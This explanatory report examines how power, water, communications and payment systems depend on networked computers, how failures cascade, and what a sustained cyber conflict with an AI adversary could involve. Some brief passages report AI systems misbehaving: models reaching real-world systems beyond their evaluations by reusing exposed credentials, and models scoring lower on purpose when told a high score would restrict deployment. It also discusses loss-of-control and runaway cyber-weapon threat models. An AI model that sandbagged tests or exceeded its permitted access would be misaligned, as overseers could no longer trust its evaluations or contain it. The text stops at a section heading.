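# Dependence on digital infrastructure and the risk of a full-scale cyber conflict with an AI adversary

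## What is digital infrastructure, and what is an AI adversary?

Modern societies run their power, water, communications, transport and payments with networked computers, and most of these services depend on one another. Someone who breaks into the right computers can stop a physical service remotely. As of late 2026, AI systems can do much of the work of breaking in. A full-scale cyber conflict with an AI adversary, which has never happened, would be a long campaign against many services at once, with AI planning and carrying out most of it.

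### From the water tower to the internet

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would quickly endanger life, safety or the economy, such as power, water, communications, transport, health care and payments. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) sets out the longer definition that the US Congress adopted in 2001, which covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Almost anything can look critical to somebody, and the national database that officials compiled grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Later policy put more weight on functions, such as supplying a town with water, and less on particular assets, such as the pump that delivers it. Focusing on functions leads to resilience, the ability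 to keep essential services running during an attack and to restore the rest quickly.

Digital infrastructure is the networks, software, data centres and control computers on which critical infrastructure runs. The European Union uses the phrase more narrowly, for one sector in a 2022 cybersecurity law. In *NIS 2 Directive Annex 1*, that sector includes internet exchange points (where networks hand traffic to each other), the services that translate web addresses into machine addresses, cloud providers, data centres and telecoms networks. It does not include the small computers that run pumps, valves and switches in a waterworks or substation. Engineers call computers that run physical equipment operational technology. A typical example is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls machinery.

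A sensor in a town's water tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller beside the pump that fills the tower. The controller compares the reading with a target level and automatically starts or stops the pump. In a remote control room, an operator watches the level on a screen and can change the target or stop the pump. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes many such layouts. In one, the control centre collects readings from outlying sites at fixed intervals, such as every five seconds or every minute. The control centre is often linked to the company's office network, because managers want production figures and engineers want to diagnose faults from their desks. The office network is in turn linked to the internet.

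So there is a path from the internet to the motor, with several barriers along it. The path is fairly new. According to NIST, early operational technology was separate from other networks and ran on specialised hardware, and operators gave up much of that isolation when they adopted standard computers and remote access. They can restore some of it by putting layers of separation between office and plant, as NIST's guide recommends, including gateways that let data through in only one direction. The guide also recommends designing equipment to fall back in stages, from full automation to manual operation.

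The pump also needs electricity. The power company needs communications to run its grid, and the communications network needs electricity. Two systems that need each other to work are called interdependent. Interdependence is one reason a fault in one place can set off a cascade, a series of failures in which each causes the next.

### Theft, interruption and damage

An intruder in the water company's computers might steal data, interrupt the service or damage equipment. Newspapers tend to call any of these a cyberattack, but the effects on the town would be very different.

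If the intruder copies customer records or drawings of the plant, the pump keeps running, so plant engineers tend to rank correct and continuous operation above secrecy. The theft may still matter a good deal, since drawings and passwords can be used in a later attack.

In an interruption, the pump stops, or staff stop it because they no longer trust what their screens show. The incidents NIST lists include blocked messages, which leave operators unable to see or command their equipment, and false readings, which can disguise a change or lead an operator to make a harmful one. The equipment is not yet damaged, so if the plant allows it, staff can work the pump by hand while colleagues wipe the computers and reload clean software. Wiping and reloading may take hours or weeks, depending on how many computers need it and whether anyone kept clean copies of the software.

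Damage, such as a burnt-out motor or a burst main, takes longest to repair. Staff can restore software from a backup, but they have to wait for a new motor to be shipped and installed, and for it to be built if the manufacturer makes that model only to order. NIST warns of "costly and difficult-to-replace equipment" in this context. Damage is also harder to cause than a stoppage, because a well-designed plant has protective devices that cut off a motor before it overheats, and separate systems that protect human life. A harmful command may cause only a shutdown unless the attacker has also defeated these protections.

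### What "full-scale" adds

An ordinary cyber incident affects one organisation, or a handful, for a limited time. Neighbouring organisations still have power and telephones, the victim can still reach its suppliers, and outside specialists can travel to help. A full-scale cyber conflict means sustained attacks on many sectors at once, including attempts to hinder repair, and much of that help would be unavailable.

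When many sectors are down, the water company competes with hospitals and grid operators for the same specialists and spare generators. While the attacks continue, cleaning a computer may not be enough, because the attacker may return through an entry point that nobody found. An attacker who wants to prolong the outage can also obstruct repairs by destroying backups or disrupting the channels that crews use to coordinate. A black start, the restarting of a dead power grid from generators that need no outside electricity, depends on those channels because engineers at many sites have to act in the right order.

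To strike so widely, an attacker needs either pre-positioning or a shared point of failure. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later. A shared point of failure is a product, supplier or signal whose failure stops many organisations at once.

### Who, or what, is attacking?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions on computers with little human direction. An AI adversary is an attacker that relies mainly on AI to plan and carry out its operations, whether or not people direct it. For example, a fraudster who names a target and leaves the rest to an agent is an AI adversary, but one who only has a chatbot polish an email is not.

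Some people already use AI as a tool in cyberattacks. Hostile states account for three quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure, according to a speech by the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. The attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap AI models to exploit familiar weaknesses. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts more speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in what hostile actors want. A government can try to deter, arrest or bargain with the people behind such attacks, and they can usually call the attack off.

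That last option disappears if people launch an AI agent and then lose control of it. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this could happen with a weapon. States already use threats to infrastructure to coerce each other, so a military agent would probably be designed to target electricity, fuel and water. Some states might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their leadership. A runaway drone eventually runs out of fuel, but software needs no fuel or ammunition and can copy itself. The argument assumes that a government would deploy a weapon it might be unable to recall, but not that the AI is cleverer than any human. Although governments have obvious reasons not to want such a weapon, Dubber and Lazar argue that rivalry will push them to deploy early. In 2025 they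 knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

Martin (2026) reported milder episodes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. These models strayed outside their tests, which is still far short of being impossible to stop.

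The remaining possibility is an AI that pursues goals of its own. A goal here means a pattern in what a system does, and it doesn't imply consciousness or malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. In one of the report's examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had been rewarded for collecting the coin but had learned to go to that location. If a far more capable system attacked infrastructure because of such a mismatch, no one would have ordered the attack or have the authority to end it.

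A runaway weapon or a misaligned AI could cause loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and people could take back control only at enormous cost or not at all. (Plant engineers use the same term when an operator can no longer command the equipment.) For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it where it had enough access and permissions to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at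 levels too low for loss of control. Measures that stop an uncontrolled AI from operating or spreading, such as cutting networks or power, are called containment.

These attackers might all look alike to the operator of a waterworks, who sees only a pump that will not start. Attribution, finding out who or what carried out an attack, therefore matters for choosing a response as well as for assigning blame. Deterrence is useless against software that no one commands, and cutting off a data centre may do little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

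### AI agents in late 2026

The best AI agents can now break into a carefully built simulation of a company network with no human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one such network, which has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Some tasks are still beyond these systems. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that earlier OpenAI model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

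### What counts as evidence

Nobody has fought a full-scale conflict with an AI adversary, so every conclusion about one rests on indirect evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Accidents show how real systems fail, often in ways no planner had imagined, and how long repairs take. But they aren't timed to do the most damage, and nobody is trying to obstruct the repair crew. Attacks by people are deliberate, and they also show which defences held. Human attackers often hold back, though, because they fear retaliation or want to keep their access for later, so a modest record of damage is weak evidence about how much damage was possible.

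Reports from the field also lag behind events and can be hard to interpret. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, while experts had yet to see a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true if attackers are switching to AI faster than they are adding new attacks. A quiet month might mean that the repairs are working, or that intruders are already inside systems and waiting.

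Tests of AI systems measure ability directly, and researchers can run them before anyone has done harm. But the results depend on the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that in the British test the model had its cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Success there does not establish that the public version could break into a real company's network, let alone burn out a pump. Tests can also understate ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test questions as tests, and that in some experiments they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their deployment.

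Computer models can trace a failure through more sectors than any real event has reached, but their results depend on which links the modeller included. The Congressional Research Service notes that several US states have said they lack the expertise to model complex infrastructure closely enough to predict the consequences of a failure. Crisis exercises, in which real officials respond to an invented attack, are good at exposing problems such as a missing legal power or an out-of-date telephone list. They do not show how likely the attack is, because the organisers made it up.

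Official forecasts may draw on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. In November 2026 the NCSC said Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Such an attack could fall far short of a full-scale conflict. The agency's earlier forecasting gives some reason for caution about this prediction, but little reassurance. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected that skilled people would still need to be involved. Nineteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra carried out an attack without them, though only on a simulated network.

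## Why do power, communications and deliveries depend on working networks?

Nearly every essential service needs electricity, and most also need a data connection. Operators keep reserves such as batteries, diesel and stocks of goods to cover interruptions. The telephone network's reserves run out within hours, and those of food shops within days. Most of the longer-lasting reserves depend on diesel deliveries.

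In 2011 the German parliament's technology assessment office published *What happens during a blackout*, a detailed study of these limits by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues. They examined a hypothetical power failure lasting at least two weeks across several German states. Their figures are informed estimates for Germany at that time, based on expert reports, interviews with operators and records of shorter blackouts.

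| Service or stock | How long its reserve lasts |
|---|---|
| Home internet router, cordless phone | No reserve |
| Local telephone exchange, on batteries | 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Mobile phone mast, on batteries | 15 minutes to 8 hours, though some have no battery |
| Water in tanks and towers | A few hours to 1 day |
| Main telephone exchange, on generators | 8 hours to 4 days |
| Food warehouse, on generators | About 34 hours on average |
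| Hospital generator fuel | 1 to 2 days |
| Food on shop shelves | 2 to 5 days |
| Waterworks generator fuel | About 5 days |

### What each service needs from the others

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to match demand from second to second. Automatic equipment on site makes the fastest corrections. For slower ones, control-room computers collect readings from power stations and substations, identify lines close to overloading, and send instructions back. If the data links fail, the power may stay on for some time, but the operators can no longer see the state of the grid. Power stations also need fuel, and many need cooling water.

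In 2009, the Swiss civil protection office scored how badly a three-week failure of one service would affect each of the others, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a very major one. Petermann and colleagues report that a loss of power scored 3 for its effect on telecommunications, while a loss of telecommunications scored 2 for its effect on power. Across all 31 services, power totalled 68 points out of a possible 93, followed by telecommunications and information systems with 45 each. These are old expert judgements, but they fit a plausible general picture in which communications stop without electricity, while a grid without communications can keep running for a time, with difficulty.

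Telephone companies give the best backup power to the equipment that serves the most customers. A local exchange serving 10,000 people gets batteries, and the main exchange above it gets generators and fuel for days. This works well when one district loses power. In a wide blackout, the local exchanges all go down when their batteries run out, and hardly anyone can reach the main exchange, even though it is still running.

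Past blackouts have cut off phone and internet connections. When some 50 million people in Canada and the United States lost power in August 2003, mobile masts in the north-eastern United States had at most six hours of battery power. Of about 9,700 computer networks in the affected area, 3,175 lost their internet connection, and 1,400 of those were still cut off after 12 hours. After a snowstorm blacked out the Münster region of Germany in 2005, 88% of the 592 residents in one survey said they had been unable to use their landlines.

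Landlines have probably become more fragile since 2009, when about half of Germany's 39 million fixed lines were still analogue. An analogue telephone draws its power from the exchange, so it works in a power cut for as long as the exchange does. Phone companies have since moved nearly all of those customers to internet telephony, which stops working when the router loses power. Mobile networks are also vulnerable. In the blackout of April 2025, coverage in Spain and Portugal shrank over several hours as backup batteries ran down. There is surprisingly little research on how phone and internet services would hold up in a longer outage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *The impacts of energy disruptions on society*, a review of 104 papers gathered in 2019 and 2020, describes the likely availability of mobile phones and the internet as a major gap in the literature.

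Water keeps flowing for a while after the power fails because it runs downhill from tanks and towers. The upper floors of tall buildings lose pressure first, since many of the pumps that serve them have no backup power. A waterworks with a generator can run at 30 to 60% of normal output, though the water may need boiling. Its control equipment and internal telephones often run on batteries that last about ten hours. After that, staff have to visit the tanks, read the levels and pressures themselves, and find some way to report them to the control room. Many sewage pumps also have no backup power, so sewage can spill from the pipes.

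Deliveries depend on computers at nearly every step. A supermarket's tills record what it sells, and the chain uses those records to order replacements from a warehouse. When the links between shop, warehouse and head office fail, nobody has complete information about what is in stock or where people need it. Warehouses hold, on average, 22 days' worth of frozen food and 5 days' worth of chilled food at normal sales, but without power the cold stores keep their temperature for only about a day. Lorries need diesel, and most petrol stations cannot pump it without electricity.

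In a power cut, payments between banks would hold up far better than payments in shops, because banks, clearing houses and central banks have generators, protected data lines and spare offices in other regions. In most places, card readers and cash machines would stop at once. A shop with its own backup power could take cards until the telephone lines failed, perhaps eight hours later, and after that customers would need cash. The banks' spare offices also need power and working networks, and an attacker who struck many regions at once might leave none of them with both.

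### Two weeks without power or telephones

If the power failed across such a region on a winter weekday and engineers could not restore it, electric trains would stop where they were, some in tunnels, and traffic would jam at junctions. People calling home would overload the mobile masts within minutes. Shops without generators would turn customers away, but few people would worry yet, because they would expect the power back by evening. By the eighth hour, most of the batteries in telephone exchanges and mobile masts would be flat, and most people would be unable to phone for an ambulance.

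Hospitals keep running through the first day of a blackout on generators that supply 5 to 10% of their normal electricity. That is enough for emergency operating theatres, ventilators and refrigerated blood, but not for scanners or the canteen. They also take in patients from less protected facilities and people whose medical equipment at home has stopped working. Between 60,000 and 80,000 people in Germany needed dialysis at the time of the study, and most dialysis centres had no backup power. Outside the hospitals, cars run out of fuel, water tanks empty and farmers use up the diesel that powers the ventilation in their animal sheds.

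By the third day many hospitals have used up their own fuel. Nearly all the region's food warehouses have shut, so nobody is refilling the shelves that anxious shoppers have started to empty. Security firms cannot deliver enough cash to meet demand. Toilets are blocked because there isn't enough water to flush them.

How well people cope at home depends partly on how much food they have stored. In a small, unrepresentative survey around Münster in 2006, a third of households had enough food for two days or less, while the German government recommended fourteen. By the end of the first week, food, insulin and blood products are seriously short. Petermann and colleagues expected a disaster in the health system by then at the latest, with very large numbers of people injured or dead unless supplies and staff arrived from outside.

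In the second week the central bank gets some banknotes through, but the shops that might accept them have no stock, and traders sell essentials at many times the usual price. Bank branches are closed. Banks outside the region are still making automatic payments for businesses inside it that have no income.

The predictions about behaviour are the weakest part of this scenario. The study includes looting and fights over food, but also warns that many common beliefs about panic and antisocial behaviour in disasters are dubious. People may well help each other more than planners expect. According to UKERC, people first want to know why the disruption is happening, how long it will last and whether their families are safe, all of which are hard to find out without telephones.

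The evidence on fuel is stronger. By the third day, hospitals, waterworks, telephone exchanges, police stations and banks all need diesel from the same depots. Germany holds large stocks by law, and workers can fill road tankers by gravity at many of the depots. Getting the fuel to the right generator in time is much harder when roads are blocked and the people who need it cannot telephone. In 2003, companies in Ontario struggled to refuel the generators at telephone exchanges, even though they were much better prepared than companies in most places. Mobile service was back to normal on the fourth day, partly because operators brought in generators from outside the province, but in a full-scale conflict neighbouring regions might need those generators themselves.

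### Outages with the power on

In the blackout scenario, computers stop because they lose power. They can also fail while the power is on, and generators don't help then. Three recent accidents show how widely a single fault can affect systems that share a point of failure.

On 19 July 2024 the US company CrowdStrike, which sells security software to large organisations, sent its customers a faulty update. Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart properly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, had already crashed. The crashes did so much damage because airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters buy this kind of software. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time, often in person, and CrowdStrike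 took until 25 July to get 97% of the affected systems back online.

Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 began in its cloud data centres in northern Virginia. Amazon later explained that two automatic programs that maintain the internet address of a database service had interfered with each other and left the address blank. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed too. Engineers restored the address after about three hours, but full recovery took roughly fifteen hours in all. The tracking site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems at some 3,500 companies, and customers of several British banks were among those cut off. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that such outages have confirmed their January 2024 warning about concentrating so much in a handful of cloud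 companies. Concentration has advantages, since a large provider can afford better engineers and more spare equipment than a small waterworks can. The large provider probably fails less often, but each failure affects many more organisations.

Several separate failures followed in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down worldwide on 11 November, and that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems. The most disruptive failure was at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control and stopped departures nationwide for about five hours on 13 November. This was only the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work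 to recover* (2026).

The FAA's nationwide ground stop appears to have had a mundane cause. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had led to a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The FAA attributed the stop to a flood of data from two sites (*FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, Halldale, 2026). The fault disrupted communications at 17 control centres. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though not all of them resulted from the stop. Three days later, officials were still considering user error, an installation problem or a faulty router (*FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop*, EconoTimes, 2026).

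In the German study, airports are among the better-protected places in a blackout because their generators let some takeoffs and landings continue. On 13 November, flights at American airports stayed on the ground even though the airports had power, runways and crews.

*FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) initially reported that it was unclear whether the problem behind the ground stop was internal or came from outside. Altman and Rogoway added later that afternoon that law enforcement officials had told CNN that preliminary reports pointed away from a cyberattack. The White House has since said there is "zero" indication that the November outages were linked or that hostile actors caused them.

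AI may still have contributed indirectly to outages of this kind. Grantham-Philips and colleagues point out that AI tools are finding more security flaws, so organisations are rushing to install fixes, and rushed fixes can cause new faults. Testing every update for a month leaves an operator exposed to attackers during that time, but installing updates the same day risks an outage like CrowdStrike's.

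Satellite timing is a less visible shared point of failure. Navigation satellites such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS) carry atomic clocks, and a cheap receiver can use their signals to set its clock to within a fraction of a millionth of a second. Many mobile networks use this timing to keep neighbouring masts in step so that they don't interfere with each other. Grid engineers use it to compare measurements taken at the same instant at distant substations, and financial firms use it to put trades in order. In January 2016 a mistake during the retirement of one GPS satellite put some of the time signals out by 13 millionths of a second. Telecoms operators dealt with alarms for about 12 hours, and digital radio in Britain suffered interruptions. If the signal were lost completely, many sites could switch to backup clocks, but these drift, and depending on their quality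 they stay accurate enough for anything from hours to weeks.

### How efficiency removes slack

Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that operators connected power grids, water systems and hospitals because it was efficient, and put off dealing with the security costs. Savings from a new data link appear in this year's accounts, but the value of resilience is nearly impossible to measure until an emergency, so resilience tends to lose out when budgets are set. Steffenson works at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has long advocated redesigning such systems. He gives no figures to support his argument, but the German study contains many examples.

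By 2011 German wholesalers were delivering medicines to pharmacies several times a day, so pharmacies kept smaller stocks than before and ran short sooner when deliveries stopped. The emergency services' old analogue radio stations had backup power for four to eight hours, while the digital network that replaced them was designed for two. In 2007 Germany also closed the last of the auxiliary hospitals it had kept for emergencies.

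Remote operation also leaves companies with fewer spare staff, because a water company that can supervise dozens of pumping stations from one screen has no everyday reason to employ enough people to staff them all. If the link fails, every station needs a visit on the same day, and the company has too few people to make them. CrowdStrike's customers faced a similar shortage in 2024, with too few technicians for the number of broken machines. *Automation, Autonomy & Megacities 2025* (Bochman and Assante, 2017) includes a fictional scenario in which attackers disable control devices throughout Bangkok's water system. Crews have neither the tools nor the time to reach them all, and manufacturers run out of replacements.

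Manual skills disappear along with staff. A dairy farmer whose milking machines stop cannot easily go back to milking by hand, which takes a lot of practice and strength, according to Petermann and colleagues. Cows left unmilked can develop infections and die. An engineer who has only run a plant from a screen may also struggle to work a manual valve. Some older methods survive for longer. In the German scenario, traders at regional stock exchanges whose backup power fails go back to pen and paper and shout their orders. Shops can write out bills by hand if the staff know the prices.

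Digital systems have also made some services more robust. Banks can move their work to another region within days because it is mostly data. A household whose landline fails may still have a mobile phone, and a laptop with a good battery can run for hours during a power cut. In ordinary years, these alternatives probably prevent far more trouble than they cause. But they work by shifting the load to something that is still running, so they help least when many things fail together.

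### AI in the control room

Infrastructure operators now use AI as well. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, utilities use it to balance supply and demand and to spot unusual behaviour on the grid, transport operators use it to coordinate traffic, and emergency call centres use it to help sort incoming reports. In most of these uses a person can still overrule the software or do without it, but that is beginning to change. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* describes early deployments, and serious discussion of more, in which AI agents make operating decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Dragos has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security for industrial systems, and "early deployments" could mean very few sites.

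In a study published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They worry most that companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe to rely on. A faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but one controlling a utility's systems could cut off power or water.

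AI depends on data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications, so it adds another interdependence to the one between power and communications. Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand with an AI system in a distant data centre. If the grid fails, the data centre can switch to its own generators, as most large ones did in the blackout of 2003. But the exchanges and masts between the data centre and the control room may lose power within hours. The operator would then have to attempt a black start, restarting the grid from a shutdown, without software that its staff use every day. Many companies probably keep a simpler program on their own premises as a precaution, but it is hard to know from outside how many do.

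Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to gradually replace human labour, leaving people fewer opportunities to step in during a failure or return to the old way of working. They want companies and governments to build in safeguards now, while changing course is still affordable. A utility could keep enough trained people to take over from the AI, but their wages would reduce the savings that made AI attractive.

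## How does a failure spread, and how much harm would a long one do?

A failure spreads when the loss of one part deprives other parts of something they need or strains them beyond what they can take. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in south-western Spain brought down the grids of Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds, and engineers needed up to 16 hours to restore them. An outage lasting months would be far more dangerous, but no large industrial country has been through one. The worst recent outages are associated with hundreds or a few thousand deaths. Much higher figures come from models or educated guesses.

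### Four kinds of interdependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds in a 2001 article, which Penn State World Campus excerpts in a course on protecting health care. Two systems are physically interdependent if each needs goods that the other supplies. For example, a railway delivers coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity. Cyber interdependency means that a system needs information to work, as a power grid needs readings from its substations.

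Systems are geographically interdependent when one local event can disrupt several of them at once. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, a fire there may cut both. Logical interdependency covers the remaining cases, which often involve human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and traffic gets worse.

"Interdependence" is used loosely here, because the cable and the power line under the bridge don't depend on each other. The distinctions are still useful, since each kind of link calls for different precautions. A hospital can store fuel, and a telephone company can run its cables over two bridges. A rumour that sends everyone to the petrol station is harder to guard against.

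An earthquake does most of its damage in one region, so help can come from outside it. A cyberattack that exploits a shared point of failure could disable control computers a thousand kilometres apart in the same minute. The failures would then spread further through physical links, as pumps lost power and generators ran out of fuel.

### Why two linked networks can collapse suddenly

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) explains how failures could spread back and forth between a power grid and the computers that control it. *Nature* published the work in 2010, and it has influenced much of the later research.

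The model has two networks, one of power stations and one of computers, with the same number of nodes in each. Within each network, links join the nodes at random, with an average of k links per node. Every power station is paired with one computer, and neither can work without the other. To keep working, a node must also belong to its network's giant cluster, the one connected group that contains a sizeable share of the network's nodes.

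The cascade begins when a random fault destroys all but a share p of the power stations. Surviving stations that have lost their connection to the giant cluster also fail, and their computers fail with them. Losing those computers breaks up the computer network, which disables more power stations, and so on until no more pairs of stations and computers fail.

To find out how much is left, let P be the share of all pairs that still work at the end. A pair chosen at random has to meet three conditions:

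1. It survived the first blow. The chance of this is p.
2. Its power station has a link to at least one other working power station. On average it has kP such links. Because the links are random, the chance of having none is e^(−kP), so the chance of having at least one is 1 − e^(−kP).
3. Its computer has a link to at least one other working computer. The chance of this is also 1 − e^(−kP).

The two networks have separate, random wiring, so the three chances can be multiplied:

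P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network the third condition disappears, and the equation becomes P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

P = 0 always solves both equations, because a dead network stays dead. If enough nodes survive the first blow, there is also a positive solution, and that is where the cascade stops. In a single network, the positive solution shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/k. In the coupled pair, it vanishes abruptly when p falls below 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network therefore breaks up at p = 0.25 and the pair collapses at about 0.61. Solving the equations for k = 4 gives these results:

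| Nodes surviving the first blow | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

At the threshold, about 31% of the pairs still work, and any further damage reduces that to zero. The collapse is abrupt because the equation squares the term 1 − e^(−kP). When P is small, that term is roughly kP, so a single network's chance of holding together shrinks in proportion to its size, while the pair's chance shrinks with the square of the size. Below a certain size, the two networks lose nodes faster than the remaining ones can support each other.

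The collapse can also slow down and then speed up again, so an observer might think too early that the worst was over. If 60% of the nodes survive the first blow, the working share in successive rounds is 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses shrink to about one and a half percentage points a round, but after the eighth round they start to grow again, and by the fifteenth nothing works. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so it could be a second or a day.

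Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected hubs helps a single network withstand random faults but makes a pair of coupled networks more vulnerable to them. A random fault will probably miss the hubs, but in a coupled pair a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

### How far real networks resemble the model

Some power stations keep running when a computer fails, and many computers have batteries. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore models two networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. When few enough nodes were dependent, the networks declined gradually instead of collapsing abruptly. If every computer needs a power station and the two networks are equally well connected, the decline is gradual when fewer than about 21% of power stations need a computer.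 So batteries and manual controls can delay failures, and enough of them could also prevent an abrupt collapse.

That result is encouraging, but it depends on how the networks are laid out. Parshani and colleagues assumed random links, whereas power lines mostly join places near each other. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) used square lattices, in which each node connects only to its neighbours. In these lattices, the collapse was abrupt at any level of coupling above zero. A single lattice broke up when fewer than 59% of its nodes survived, and a fully coupled pair did so below 83%.

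A more basic objection is that when a power line fails, its current immediately shifts to every parallel path, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of kilometres away rather than next to it. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared simple measures of connection with a simulation of power flows, using data on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and a standard test network. Across all the simulations, the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.48. Some faults that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts.

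The simpler method can lead to bad advice. A 2009 paper argued that failures at lightly used substations could do disproportionate damage, and it drew attention from the US government and the press. When Hines and colleagues simulated the loss of ten lightly used nodes, the blackouts cut off 5% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 72% for the ten busiest. They concluded that protecting the busiest substations would probably be good value. Their simulation was also simplified and left out the grid's links to communications.

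In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) added those links to a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. In their simulations, a control centre received measurements over a communications network and, every simulated minute, calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve overloaded lines. The researchers then disabled nodes at random and varied how many places the control centre could reach.

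Korkali and colleagues tried three assumptions about backup power and control. In one version, the communications equipment never lost power. In another, a site that had lost half its electricity supply had a 50% chance of losing its communications too. More coupling between the power and communications networks made the grid safer in both versions. It increased the danger only in the third, where any communications failure immediately shut down the power equipment at the same site. They regard that version as unrealistic because engineers design grids so that local automatic controls keep working when the link to the control centre fails.

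This is a strong objection to using the 2010 model as a forecast for a power grid, but it is weaker if there is an attacker. The communications network in these simulations delivers either correct orders or none, while an intruder might send false ones. Korkali and colleagues acknowledge that automation can let a cyberattack reach more critical components. For example, an intruder could overload a distant line through the connection a control centre uses to relieve it.

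Connecting one power grid to another also has mixed effects. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a moderate number of connections cut the chance of a large cascade in one grid by 70%, because the neighbouring grid could absorb extra load. Beyond a certain number, additional connections did more harm than good.

The abstract model is still a useful warning that steady, manageable losses can come just before a collapse, but a government can't use it to measure how close its own grid is to one.

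### Ninety seconds in Spain

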